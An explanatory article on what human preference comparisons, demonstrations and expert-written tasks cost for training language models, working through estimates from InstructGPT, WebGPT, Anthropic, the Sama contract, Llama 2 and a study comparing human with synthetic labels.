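# What human preference labels and expert-written tasks cost for training AI models

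## What counts as one label, and how its cost is worked out

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from huge amounts of existing text and then from a much smaller amount of material made for training. AI developers pay people to create this material by writing example answers, judging which of two model answers is better, and writing difficult problems with a way to check the solution. Developers often buy the work through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages the workers and sells the finished data. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) notes that the developers of leading models usually do not disclose what they pay for it. Most of the available figures are therefore estimates, and they can differ widely just because they use different units.

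### What the workers produce

Much of the demand for paid judgements came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Workers first write example answers, called demonstrations, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Workers then compare the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The difference between the scores of answers A and B represents the log-odds that a person would prefer A. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, and reinforcement learning shifts it towards answers that score well. This last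 step needs no new human labels, so the labelling cost comes from the demonstrations and comparisons.

The machine-learning researcher Lambert explains in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that comparisons suit requests with no single right answer, such as a poem or a kind reply. Where a right answer exists, developers increasingly train on tasks with automatic graders. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the field for the research group Epoch AI, describe the process. The model attempts a task inside an RL environment, a simulated setting such as a code repository or a copied website. A grader, such as a set of software tests, scores each attempt, and training reinforces the strategies that succeeded. For each task, the developer pays a specialist once to write the problem and make sure its grader is reliable, and the model can then attempt the problem many times.

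### The units on the bill

A buyer may pay by any of these units:

- a comparison, also called a preference pair: one judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better
- a ranking: one ordering of several answers to a prompt
- a conversation turn: one prompt and the model's reply to it, within a longer exchange
- a whole conversation, whatever its number of turns
- a demonstration: an example answer that a person writes for the model to imitate
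- an expert-written task: a problem set by a specialist, with a checked answer, a test or a list of grading criteria.

Conversations are easy to miscount. In some projects the worker judges only the last turn, while in others the worker chooses between two answers at every turn and continues from the preferred one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert notes that developers commonly make each turn of such a conversation a separate training prompt. An eight-turn conversation could then appear as one item on the invoice and eight in the dataset.

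Rankings inflate the count much faster. One ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, because each answer pairs with K − 1 others and each pair counts once. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking. If a buyer pays $18 for a ranking (an invented price), each comparison costs $3 with four answers and 50 cents with nine. Ranking nine answers takes longer than ranking four, but the work grows more slowly than the number of pairs. A worker who chooses the pairs well can sort nine answers with 19 judgements.

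The 36 comparisons also give less information than 36 separate ones would. The eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. All 36 concern the same prompt and the same nine texts, so if the worker misread the prompt, the mistake affects the whole set. Ouyang and colleagues found comparisons within a ranking "very correlated". When they shuffled the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, which means it learned the peculiarities of the training examples and did worse on new ones. They solved this by feeding in all the pairs from a prompt together. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), at the Chinese company Tencent, had the same problem in *HRLAIF* and used the same solution.

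Li and colleagues' figures imply two different prices per pair for human labelling. They put it at ¥6.3 a pair, with three people judging each pair. At that rate the 36 pairs from nine answers should cost ¥227, but they give about ¥150 per prompt, or ¥4.2 a pair, without explaining the difference. Perhaps people work faster when they see the same nine answers repeatedly.

### Building a price from the bottom up

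The most transparent way to estimate a price is to add up the labour:

price = (hourly pay × hours × workers per item + review) ÷ share of items accepted × (1 + vendor mark-up)

Several workers may judge the same item because people disagree; InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Review can be a quick check or a large job. For an expert-written task, it may include a blind solve, in which another specialist works through the problem without seeing the answer, and repeated attempts to fool the grader. Dividing by the share of work accepted assumes that the vendor pays for rejected work too. If workers aren't paid for rejected work, the true price is lower than the formula gives.

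The two examples below are invented. In the first, two crowd workers judge a simple comparison. In the second, a specialist writes a task in three hours, and a colleague on the same pay reviews it in one.

| | Simple comparison | Expert-written task |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $20 | $90 |
| Paid time per item | 2 × 3 minutes = 0.1 hour | 3 + 1 hours = 4 hours |
| Labour | $2.00 | $360 |
| Labour ÷ share accepted | $2.00 ÷ 0.80 = $2.50 | $360 ÷ 0.75 = $480 |
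| Price with a 40% mark-up | $3.50 | $672 |

The task costs 192 times as much as the comparison. Hourly pay contributes a factor of 4.5, paid time a factor of 40, and the lower acceptance rate a factor of 1.07. The mark-up is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the ratio. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, paid time accounts for 70% of the gap and pay for 29%. If the pay rates were swapped, the three-minute comparison would cost $15.75 at the specialist's $90 an hour, and the four-hour task would still cost $149 at $20 an hour.

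Different inputs would change the shares, but pay would have to reach $800 an hour to have as large an effect as time. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (October 2026) reported that recruiters were advertising half that, $400 an hour, for attorneys.

The weakness of this method is that someone has to guess the hours. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) gives a deliberately low estimate of what it would cost to have people write the text that language models learn from. It assumes a writing speed of 30 words a minute, which leaves no time for thought, and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that speed and wage, writing the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560. The actual investment in the 15th edition, excluding printing, was $32 million, nearly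 400 times as much. Kandpal and Raffel needed only a lower bound, but an estimate of what an expert task actually costs would be too low if it counted only typing time.

An actual bill is better evidence, when one is available. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop* (2026) itemises one for 5,000 hate-speech labels on TikTok comments, bought through the crowd-work platform Prolific at £9 an hour. The workers received £234 and the platform £77.92, a total of $416, or 8.3 cents a label. Of the workers' pay, £72 went on a test and a pilot, so a small project can spend nearly a third of its wages before the main job starts. The workers sorted single comments into categories, which is quicker than comparing two long answers, so 8.3 cents is not a good estimate of the price of a comparison.

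### Pay rate and price

A job advertisement gives the worker's pay rate. The price is what the AI developer pays the supplier, and it also covers review, rejected work and the supplier's share. If an attorney earns $400 an hour and the supplier adds a 40% mark-up, the developer pays $560 an hour, before any review or rejected work. An advertised rate may also be well above what the average worker on a project earns.

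People easily confuse the two ways of stating the supplier's share: mark-up, which is a percentage of the workers' pay, and margin, which is a percentage of the total price. A mark-up of m corresponds to a margin of m/(1 + m). For example, Prolific's £77.92 was a mark-up of 33% on the workers' £234 and a margin of 25% on the total bill.

The gap between margin and mark-up widens as the supplier's share grows. Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other specialists for AI developers, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of financial documents obtained by The Information. The account gives Mercor's gross margin as about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If contractors' pay is its only direct cost, those margins equal mark-ups of 37% and 49%. The 40% mark-up in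 the invented examples falls between them. At the 49% mark-up, a customer pays $149 for work that earns contractors $100, whereas treating the 33% margin as a mark-up would give a price of $133.

### Estimating from a price list

Researchers without their own cost data have often used a published price. Google Cloud listed human classification work at $90 to $129 per 1,000 units, depending on the pricing tier, with 50 words to a unit. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) takes the midpoint, about 11 cents per 50 words, and applies it to a Reddit post with two candidate summaries, which together average 304 words. That gives 304 × $0.11 ÷ 50, or $0.67 per comparison. The researchers acknowledged that they had left out annotator training and the difference between expert and crowd workers.

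A price per word rises only with length, so 300 words of contract law cost the same as 300 words about a quarrel between flatmates. At $20 an hour, $0.67 buys two minutes of one person's time and leaves nothing for a second opinion, a reviewer or the vendor. That is believable for fast crowd work with one judgement per item, but far too low for careful work. *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost* (2021), which used the same price list two years earlier, includes a warning that actual human labelling often costs more.

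Later papers also reuse list-price figures outside their original context. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) repeats the whole calculation, including the 304 words. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote that each comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* had "cost them" $0.67 through Google's service, although the figure there is an estimate, not a record of spending. They compared it with an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and concluded that a demonstration costs one to two times as much as a comparison. Dividing those estimates by $0.67 gives about 0.75 and 1.5, so on these numbers a demonstration might be cheaper than a comparison. That would be odd because, as Lambert says, judging an answer is far easier than writing one.

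### Dividing a total by a count

The remaining, top-down method divides what a developer spent, or what a vendor earned, by the number of items, though both numbers can be misleading.

Working out a price per item from a vendor's revenue requires knowing what the revenue figure includes and which period it covers. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, points out that Mercor's gross revenue is everything customers spend, before the contractors take their share. Dividing it by the number of items delivered therefore gives the price customers paid per item, not what contractors earned. Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, while its annualised revenue in June, which projects that month's pace over a full year, was $2 billion. Half a year at June's pace would be $1 billion, so dividing that by the items delivered from January to June would overstate the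 price by 63%. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports revenue of nearly $1 billion from AI training for Mercor's competitor Handshake, which is also a gross, annualised figure.

The number of labels to divide the total cost by depends on the unit, which is ambiguous for rankings and conversations, and on whether the count covers all items delivered or only those used. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract for preference data, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks and the developer throws out much of the early material while both sides settle the instructions. If such a contract brought 50,000 comparisons and the developer discarded a fifth of them (both numbers are invented), each comparison delivered would cost $10 and each one used would cost $12.50. Vendors also tend to discount the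 first batches to win a customer, so the price in a trial order may not last.

Prices for expert-written tasks may not even cover the same kind of product. Barber and Denain found that companies often sell environments and tasks together. One copied spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment commonly holds just one, so the price per task depends heavily on how the buyer spreads the cost of the environment. Two founders of environment companies independently told them that a customer pays roughly four to five times as much for exclusive use. A vendor that sells one task to five developers without exclusivity therefore earns about what a single exclusive buyer would have paid, and dividing its revenue by the number of tasks it built gives a price higher than any of the five paid.

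## Crowd labelling for the first RLHF models, 2020 to 2022

The early RLHF papers describe the labelling work in detail but give little information about its cost. Three of them came from OpenAI. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) covers models trained to summarise Reddit posts, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) covers a model trained to answer questions using a search engine, and the third, by Ouyang and colleagues, covers InstructGPT. None of the three gives an hourly rate.

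| Project | Workers | Items | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | at least 36 | 64,832 comparisons | "thousands of labeler hours" in total | hourly, no rate given |
| WebGPT | 56 | 21,548 comparisons, 6,209 demonstrations | 10 minutes per comparison, 15 per demonstration | hourly, no rate given |
| InstructGPT | about 40 | rankings for 51,094 prompts | no average given | no rate given |

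Turning these times into costs therefore requires guessing what workers were paid. The estimates below assume $15 an hour, or 25 cents a minute, unless another rate is stated. Using the same rate for every project means that differences between the estimates come from the work itself. A reader who thinks $30 is more likely can double the results. The estimates cover labour only and exclude review and any vendor's share.

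### Summaries and web answers

WebGPT allows the simplest calculation, because Nakano and colleagues report average times:

- comparison: 10 minutes × $0.25 = $2.50
- demonstration: 15 minutes × $0.25 = $3.75

The whole collection comes to about 5,100 hours and $77,000. A demonstration costs 1.5 times as much as a comparison at any hourly rate, provided the rate is the same for both tasks. This ratio is based on recorded working times, so it is better evidence than a ratio between two estimated prices.

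Workers spent ten minutes on each comparison. They read a question and two answers with their references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the references supported each claim, scored the answers on several criteria and then gave an overall verdict. For most of the project, all the annotations except the verdict were optional in nine out of ten comparisons. The final training used only the verdict, so part of the $2.50 spent on each comparison went towards careful reading and annotations that the reward model did not use. The researchers also kept about 5,500 comparisons for evaluation. Dividing the cost of all the comparisons by the roughly 16,000 that trained the final reward models gives $3.37 per training comparison.

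Five of the contractors produced about half of the data. At average speed, this would have taken each of them roughly 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. Most of the contractors had at least an undergraduate degree, and each completed a paid trial of a few hours before joining.

For the summaries, the available figure is a total of "thousands" of hours of labour for 64,832 comparisons. Each thousand hours adds 56 seconds and 23 cents to a comparison, so the labour could have cost from 46 cents a comparison, at 2,000 hours, to $2.08, at 9,000 hours. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* uses list prices to estimate $0.67 for the same kind of Reddit comparison, which would correspond to about 2,900 hours. That is possible but near the bottom of the range.

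The summaries were only 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so workers could read them quickly. But before seeing the original post, they had to write down what they understood from each summary, because this exposed ambiguities they would otherwise miss. They then gave their preference on a nine-point scale.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that a single worker agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, while the majority choice of three workers agreed 77% of the time. If the project took 5,000 hours, a comparison cost $1.16, and having three people judge each one would have raised that to $3.47. The researchers usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT, citing cost.

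None of these figures includes the researchers' own time. Stiennon and colleagues wrote the instructions, did some comparisons themselves to check the workers' judgement, answered questions in a shared chat room and held video calls about disagreements. They call this time "significant" but don't count the hours. An outside buyer would have to provide similar supervision or pay a vendor for it.

### InstructGPT's rankings

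Estimating the cost of InstructGPT's labels requires more assumptions, because Ouyang and colleagues report neither pay nor average time. A screenshot of the labelling interface shows a timer at 5 minutes 39 seconds, but nothing indicates whether that was typical. They give no budget either, and say only that data collection and computing together cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3, the model they started from.

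For each answer, the worker gave a quality score from 1 to 7 and responded to a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or gave harmful advice. After scoring four to nine answers, the worker ranked them. Workers therefore probably spent most of their time on the individual answers, so it is reasonable to assume that a ranking takes a fixed number of minutes per answer.

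If pay is *w* per minute and each answer takes *t* minutes, ranking *K* answers costs *wtK*. The ranking contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each comparison costs 2*wt*/(K − 1). The table shows the results for three sets of assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour | $10 | $15 | $25 |
| Minutes per answer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ranking of 4 answers | $0.67 | $2.00 | $5.00 |
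| Ranking of 9 answers | $1.50 | $4.50 | $11.25 |
| Comparison, from 4 answers | $0.11 | $0.33 | $0.83 |
| Comparison, from 9 answers | $0.04 | $0.13 | $0.31 |

A ranking might therefore have cost from 67 cents to $11.25, and a comparison from 4 to 83 cents. Under the middle assumptions, labour for all 51,094 prompts would have cost between $102,000 and $230,000, depending on how many answers workers usually ranked.

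The cost per usable comparison is somewhat higher than the table shows. The instructions encouraged workers to tie answers of similar quality, and the researchers dropped tied pairs before training. If a worker ties two answers out of four, five usable comparisons remain instead of six, and the middle estimate rises from 33 to 40 cents.

Assuming pay of $15 an hour for both, a WebGPT comparison costs an estimated 7.5 to 20 times as much as an InstructGPT one, because WebGPT's workers spent longer on each answer and OpenAI got only one comparison out of each sitting.

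InstructGPT's demonstrations are even harder to price. Workers wrote fewer than the 12,725 in the training set, because some early prompts consisted of an instruction and several worked examples, and the researchers made multiple training items from one instruction by choosing different subsets of its examples. The answers were also short. For prompts written by contractors, the median demonstration was 18 tokens, or about a dozen words. The cost per training item would therefore be well below the cost of a full, carefully written answer.

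One piece of indirect evidence about pay comes from a voluntary, anonymous survey, in which 17 of the 19 InstructGPT workers who responded agreed that they had been paid fairly. About half of the workforce did not respond. The respondents included Americans, Filipinos and Bangladeshis, for whom a fair wage could mean very different sums, so the result does little to narrow the range of possible pay.

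### Anthropic's conversations and the $60,000 total

Anthropic collected its comparisons during live conversations. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowd workers chatted with a model that offered two answers at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the better answer, while those doing red teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour, chose the more harmful one.

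Under this arrangement, each comparison also includes the work of thinking of something to say at each turn. OpenAI mostly got its prompts without paying labellers to write them. Customers had written 80% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, and 98% of WebGPT's comparisons used questions from a Reddit forum. Anthropic's approach also made labelling a continuing expense. Later in the project, the researchers retrained their models roughly every week and gave workers the new versions, so that new comparisons would cover the models' improved answers.

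The money figure comes from a related Anthropic project. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues released 38,961 red-team attacks, each a conversation between a worker and a model. They put the cost of crowd workers at $60,000 or more, according to Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, who derive a cost per item from it. The paper's count and the roughly 45,000 conversations in the public dataset give two answers:

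- $60,000 ÷ 38,961 = $1.54
- $60,000 ÷ 45,000 = $1.33

Banerjee and colleagues round this to a range of $1.30 to $1.55 and use $1.30 as the cost of one human preference pair in an experiment comparing human and AI-made training data. They describe the $1.30 figure as a plausible price for commissioning such data today, not a record of what each of their datasets cost. They also test how much their results depend on this figure.

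The $1.30 per conversation is still a loose proxy for the price of a comparison, mainly because the $60,000 paid for adversarial conversations, each of which can contain several comparisons. If the workers chose between two answers at every turn, as Bai and colleagues describe, and a conversation had four turns (an assumption), each comparison would cost about 33 cents. Even that figure may not apply to ordinary comparisons, because inventing an attack takes more effort than judging two finished answers.

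Other problems push the true price up. The $60,000 is a minimum, and the $1.30 is the bottom of a range calculated from it. Both figures cover only the workers' labour, not platform fees, review or researchers' time. These omissions could offset the error in the unit, but only if they quadrupled the labour cost, from 33 cents back to $1.30. The platform fee in the hate-speech project that used Prolific added a third.

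Banerjee and colleagues apply the same $1.30 per comparison to Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, where it is more plausible. At $15 an hour, $1.30 pays for 5.2 minutes, and 64,832 comparisons of that length would take about 5,600 hours. This is consistent with the reported "thousands of labeler hours", but it doesn't validate the figure for other datasets. Banerjee and colleagues also use the Stanford Human Preferences collection, which comes from existing Reddit data, so nobody commissioned those preferences individually.

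In 2021, Kiela and colleagues estimated a cost of a similar order of magnitude, at $0.50 to $1.00 per human-made example, or two to four minutes of work at $15 an hour. In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) estimate that a person could write the 15 starter examples for their dataset in about an hour. That is four minutes each, which would cost $1.00 at the same rate. About $1 is therefore a reasonable reference figure for a short, self-contained item from this period. WebGPT's comparisons cost much more because they took ten minutes, and InstructGPT's cost less because each ranking produced many comparisons.

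### What OpenAI paid Sama and what the workers took home

All these estimates start from the worker's pay, which can be a small part of what the developer spends. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, documented the difference between the two amounts for one vendor. In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a tool that detects harmful text. The workers did not compare model answers, so the contract prices are not prices for RLHF data.

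OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Perrigo found from payslips and interviews that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. The contracted rate was roughly six to nine times that. Sama disputed the wages and said that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, which would make the contracted rate 3.3 to 8.6 times take-home pay.

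Tax accounted for some of the difference between OpenAI's $12.50 hourly rate and the labellers' take-home pay, and Sama said that the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and the analysts who checked the work, so the difference was not all profit. Adding a 40% mark-up to the $1.32 an hour that labellers earned would give an estimate of $1.85, far below the rate OpenAI paid.

The price per passage depends on how many passages each labeller was expected to label in a shift, which is also disputed. Three employees said Sama expected 150 to 250 in a nine-hour shift, while the company said 70. If OpenAI paid the $12.50 hourly rate only for the labellers' own time, each shift cost it $112.50, or 45 to 75 cents a passage by the employees' figures and $1.61 by Sama's.

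The contract total offers a rough check. OpenAI sent Sama "tens of thousands" of passages and put the value of the contracts at about $150,000, less than the $200,000 originally agreed because Sama ended the work early. Even at 100,000 passages, that is $1.50 each, which is closer to Sama's account. This doesn't settle the matter, because several people may have labelled the same passage and the targets may have been higher than what workers achieved.

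At $12.50 an hour, a ten-minute WebGPT comparison would cost $2.08, not far below the $2.50 calculated from assumed pay of $15 an hour. But the $12.50 is a vendor's full charge for staff in Nairobi, whereas the $15 is assumed to go to the worker. About three-quarters of WebGPT's data came through the vendor Surge AI, so if Surge's contractors earned $15 an hour, OpenAI would have paid $2.50 per comparison plus whatever Surge added.

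## Vendor prices and AI labels, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models whose chat versions it had trained on about 1.4 million human comparisons, more than 20 times as many as OpenAI had collected for its summaries. Meta bought the comparisons from vendors and did not publish the price. The best-known estimate comes from Lambert, who was then helping to lead RLHF work at the AI company Hugging Face and has revised the estimate several times since.

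### The Llama 2 estimate

Lambert covered the model in his newsletter, Interconnects, on the day it came out. He estimated that the preference data would have cost about $25 million at market rates, but later in the same post he gave a figure of $20 million. On the Latent Space podcast episode *Llama 2* that day, he said he had taken the cost of Hugging Face's pilot contract for a small amount of similar data and scaled it up to Meta's volume. He didn't give the contract's price per item. He added that an amount on the order of $10 million would not surprise him, because OpenAI was rumoured to have spent about that much on ChatGPT.

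The next day he cut the estimate to about $8 million, because he had confused prompts with conversation turns. As he explained in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, each prompt in Meta's data stood for a conversation of four turns, and each turn counted as a comparison. The 1.4 million comparisons therefore came from about 350,000 conversations.

| Estimated total | Cost per comparison | Cost per four-turn conversation |
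|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $17.86 | $71 |
| $20 million | $14.29 | $57 |
| $8 million | $5.71 | $23 |

If his mistake was that he applied the price of a whole conversation to each comparison, the original totals imply that he assumed about $14 to $18 per conversation. Dividing by four gives $3.57 to $4.46 per comparison and $5 million to $6.25 million for the whole dataset.

That is less than the $8 million he settled on, and his accounts of the correction differ slightly. In the newsletter's note he called the error a factor of two, though going from $20 million to $8 million is a factor of 2.5. On a later episode of the Latent Space podcast, *RLHF 201*, he called it a factor of four. There he gave a range of $6 million to $8 million, or $4.29 to $5.71 per comparison, and said Meta might have spent more, since it probably bought other data and threw some away. A fair reading of the corrected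 estimate is about $4 to $6 per comparison.

His later figures are higher again. A 2024 Interconnects post about Llama 3.1, the successor to Llama 2, put Meta's likely spending on preference data at $10 million to $20 million or more, based on the Llama 2 numbers and "other rumors". Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* (January 2025) gave the same $10 million to $20 million for all of Llama 2's post-training, meaning everything Meta did to the model after the initial training on text. This total includes staff, demonstrations and safety work, so dividing it by 1.4 million comparisons, which gives $7 to $14 each, overstates the cost of a comparison.

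The January 2025 post also gives a general price of $5 to $20 per human comparison. The upper end can't apply to Llama 2, because at $20 each the comparisons alone would have cost $28 million, more than Lambert's estimate for all of post-training. A price of $20 is more plausible for difficult subjects. Lambert said in 2023 that vendors had very few workers who knew much about code, so comparisons of code arrived far more slowly.

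All these figures come from one experienced buyer, whose first estimate rested on a small contract. They are a useful guide to what vendors charged, but they do not independently confirm one another.

### What a $500,000 contract buys

The typical smaller contract of about $500,000 would buy 25,000 to 100,000 comparisons at $5 to $20 each. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons arrived in 14 stages, an average of 100,000 per stage, which is the most such a contract could buy.

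Fewer than that are used in training, because the buyer discards much of the early material. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the team hopes to see the model improve by week four or five of the six. A team that is new to the process may not manage this, and then has to spend the last weeks collecting comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust. Hugging Face had a similar problem with the data it bought. In many of the pairs, both answers were bad, and the team didn't know whether it could use them.

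Comparisons also become less useful as the model changes. Developers prefer to collect them on answers from the current model or a closely related one, so the first batch may be of little use by the time the fifth arrives. On Latent Space, Lambert guessed that outsiders with all of Meta's Llama 2 data would find perhaps 20 to 40% of it useful. At $5.71 per comparison, Meta would have paid $14 to $29 for each one that another developer could use.

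### Why other estimates are about ten times lower

Other sources put the cost of a human comparison below a dollar. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimates 67 cents from Google's price list. Li and colleagues' ¥6.3 is about 88 cents, or 29 cents for each of the three people who judged the pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on reward models from the Chinese developer Skywork, gives 10 to 70 cents per pair, for work that takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes.

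| Estimate | Price per comparison | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $0.10–0.70 | 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 | list price for 304 words, one judgement |
| Li and colleagues | about $0.88 | three judgements per pair |
| Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 | workers' labour only |
| Interconnects, Llama 2 after correction | about $5.71 | vendor's market rate, four-turn conversations |
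| Interconnects, January 2025 | $5–20 | general range for human preference data |

Differences in labeling time explain most of the gap. A person who reads 240 words a minute can read two one-line answers, about 40 words, in 10 seconds. At that speed, the 304 words in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* take about 75 seconds. In HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, the average example is 1,052 tokens, or roughly 800 words, so reading alone takes more than three minutes. If the worker also has to check facts or explain the choice, ten minutes is realistic, as it was for WebGPT.

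The rest of the gap comes from rejected work and the vendor's mark-up. At $20 an hour, two minutes of labour costs 67 cents and ten minutes costs $3.33. If the buyer can use 80% of the work and the vendor adds a 40% mark-up, each usable ten-minute comparison costs $5.83, close to the corrected Llama 2 figure. That is 8.75 times the 67 cents, with longer work contributing a factor of 5 and rejected work and the mark-up together a factor of 1.75. These inputs are assumptions, but they show that the low and high estimates can both be right for different work.

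Multi-turn conversations take longer because the worker must also write each new message, but each one yields several comparisons. Latent Space quotes Lambert as saying that buyers can generally trade four-turn chats for a larger number of single-turn prompts. Meta's workers also had to rate on a four-step scale how much better the preferred answer was, and label whether each answer was safe. Lambert's rule of thumb is that cost rises roughly in line with the minutes per task, so each extra rating raises the cost.

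In his 2026 book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert widened his range again. He puts one piece of human preference data at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. The new lower limit brings his range close to the estimates based on labour alone.

### What a comparison by a language model costs

With AI feedback, a language model chooses between the two answers in place of a person. In a January 2025 post, Lambert puts the cost at less than one cent per AI comparison and $5 to $20 per human one, so a human comparison costs at least 500 times as much.

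Banerjee and colleagues itemise their costs for making synthetic comparisons, in which models write the conversation and both answers, and also judge the answers. They used a small model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to write and a 32-billion-parameter model to judge, and priced both at a commercial provider's per-token rates.

| | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
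| Writing the texts | $15.56 | $12.64 |
| Judging the pairs | $1,052.67 | $2,111.78 |
| Pairs in the final dataset | 105,128 | 109,639 |
| Cost per pair | 1.02 cents | 1.94 cents |

Judging accounts for about 99% of the cost because the judge compared each pair 32 times, with the answers in random order, and the majority decided. Each vote cost 0.03 cents for helpfulness and 0.06 cents for summaries. A single vote per pair would have cost a small fraction as much, at the risk of more errors. The other 31 votes added only about a cent or two per pair, while a second human opinion costs as much as the first.

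### The same budget spent on people or on a model

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI labels at equal spending, whereas earlier work usually compared equal numbers of labels. At a rough price of $1.30 per human pair, based on Anthropic's red-team labour costs, the human data in their experiment costs 127 times as much per pair as the synthetic helpfulness data and 67 times as much as the synthetic summaries.

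The researchers trained three models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on two tasks: giving helpful replies and summarising Reddit posts. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answer in each pair, then underwent direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The budgets for human and synthetic data were $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000. To test whether human data would eventually match synthetic data, the researchers added a $13,000 budget for human data alone, which paid for 10,000 pairs. Budgets from $100 to $1,000 paid for 76 to 769 human pairs, compared with about 9,800 to 98,000 synthetic pairs for helpfulness.

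Another language model compared each trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judging model chose the trained model's answer.

On helpfulness, synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars. Spending more added little, and Olmo's win rate fell from 88% at $400 to 79% at $1,000. Models trained on HelpSteer3, the best of the three human sources, barely improved on their untrained versions at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, the human data overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. That budget is 33 to 65 times the $200 to $400 at which synthetic data had already reached high win rates.

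Human data did not match synthetic data on summaries for any of the three models. Llama's best win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% with no human data to 20% after $300 was spent on it, and recovered to its original level only at about $7,800. At $15,600 it reached 53%, which was below what synthetic data had achieved for a few hundred dollars.

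Splitting the $13,000 between the two sources didn't help either. The researchers tried spending between 95% and 99% of the money on human data, and in nearly every case the average result was worse than using the better source alone. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that they can make up most of the dataset even with a small share of the budget. If 10% of the money went to synthetic pairs, there would be about 14 of them for every human pair.

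The source of the human judgements also mattered. All three models got worse after training on the Stanford Human Preferences collection, which infers preferences from Reddit votes. Nobody asked the voters to judge helpfulness, and forum comments differ in style from an assistant's replies.

The researchers checked that their conclusions held for human prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per pair, a narrow range compared with published estimates. At the corrected Llama 2 figure of $5.71, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $57,000 instead of $13,000, and at $5 to $20 they would cost $50,000 to $200,000. These higher prices would strengthen the case for synthetic data. At 10 cents, the bottom of Skywork's range, the pairs would cost $1,000, and human data would beat synthetic data on helpfulness at the same budget for two of the three models. That assumes 10-second judgements would be as good as those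 in HelpSteer3, which is doubtful.

The experiment has other limits. All three trained models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, not the whole model. A language model judged which answers won, and it could be biased toward the same kinds of answers as the model that labelled the synthetic data. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task and agreed with this judge 66 to 78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. This is evidence against large errors, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest bias.

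The choice of model probably hurt the synthetic data's results. A single 8-billion-parameter model generated all of the data, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this lack of variety explains why the results levelled off so early. With a stronger model, they might have levelled off at a higher point, at a somewhat higher price.

### What developers still buy from people

Developers cut back on human-written demonstrations before other kinds of human work. While training Llama 2, Meta examined 180 examples and found that its model's answers were often as good as human-written ones. It used 27,540 demonstrations and shifted more effort to comparisons. In 2024, Interconnects described comparisons as the only human data left in the standard recipe. It quoted Thomas Scialom, who led this work for Llama 3, as saying that he would spend his entire alignment data budget on comparisons.

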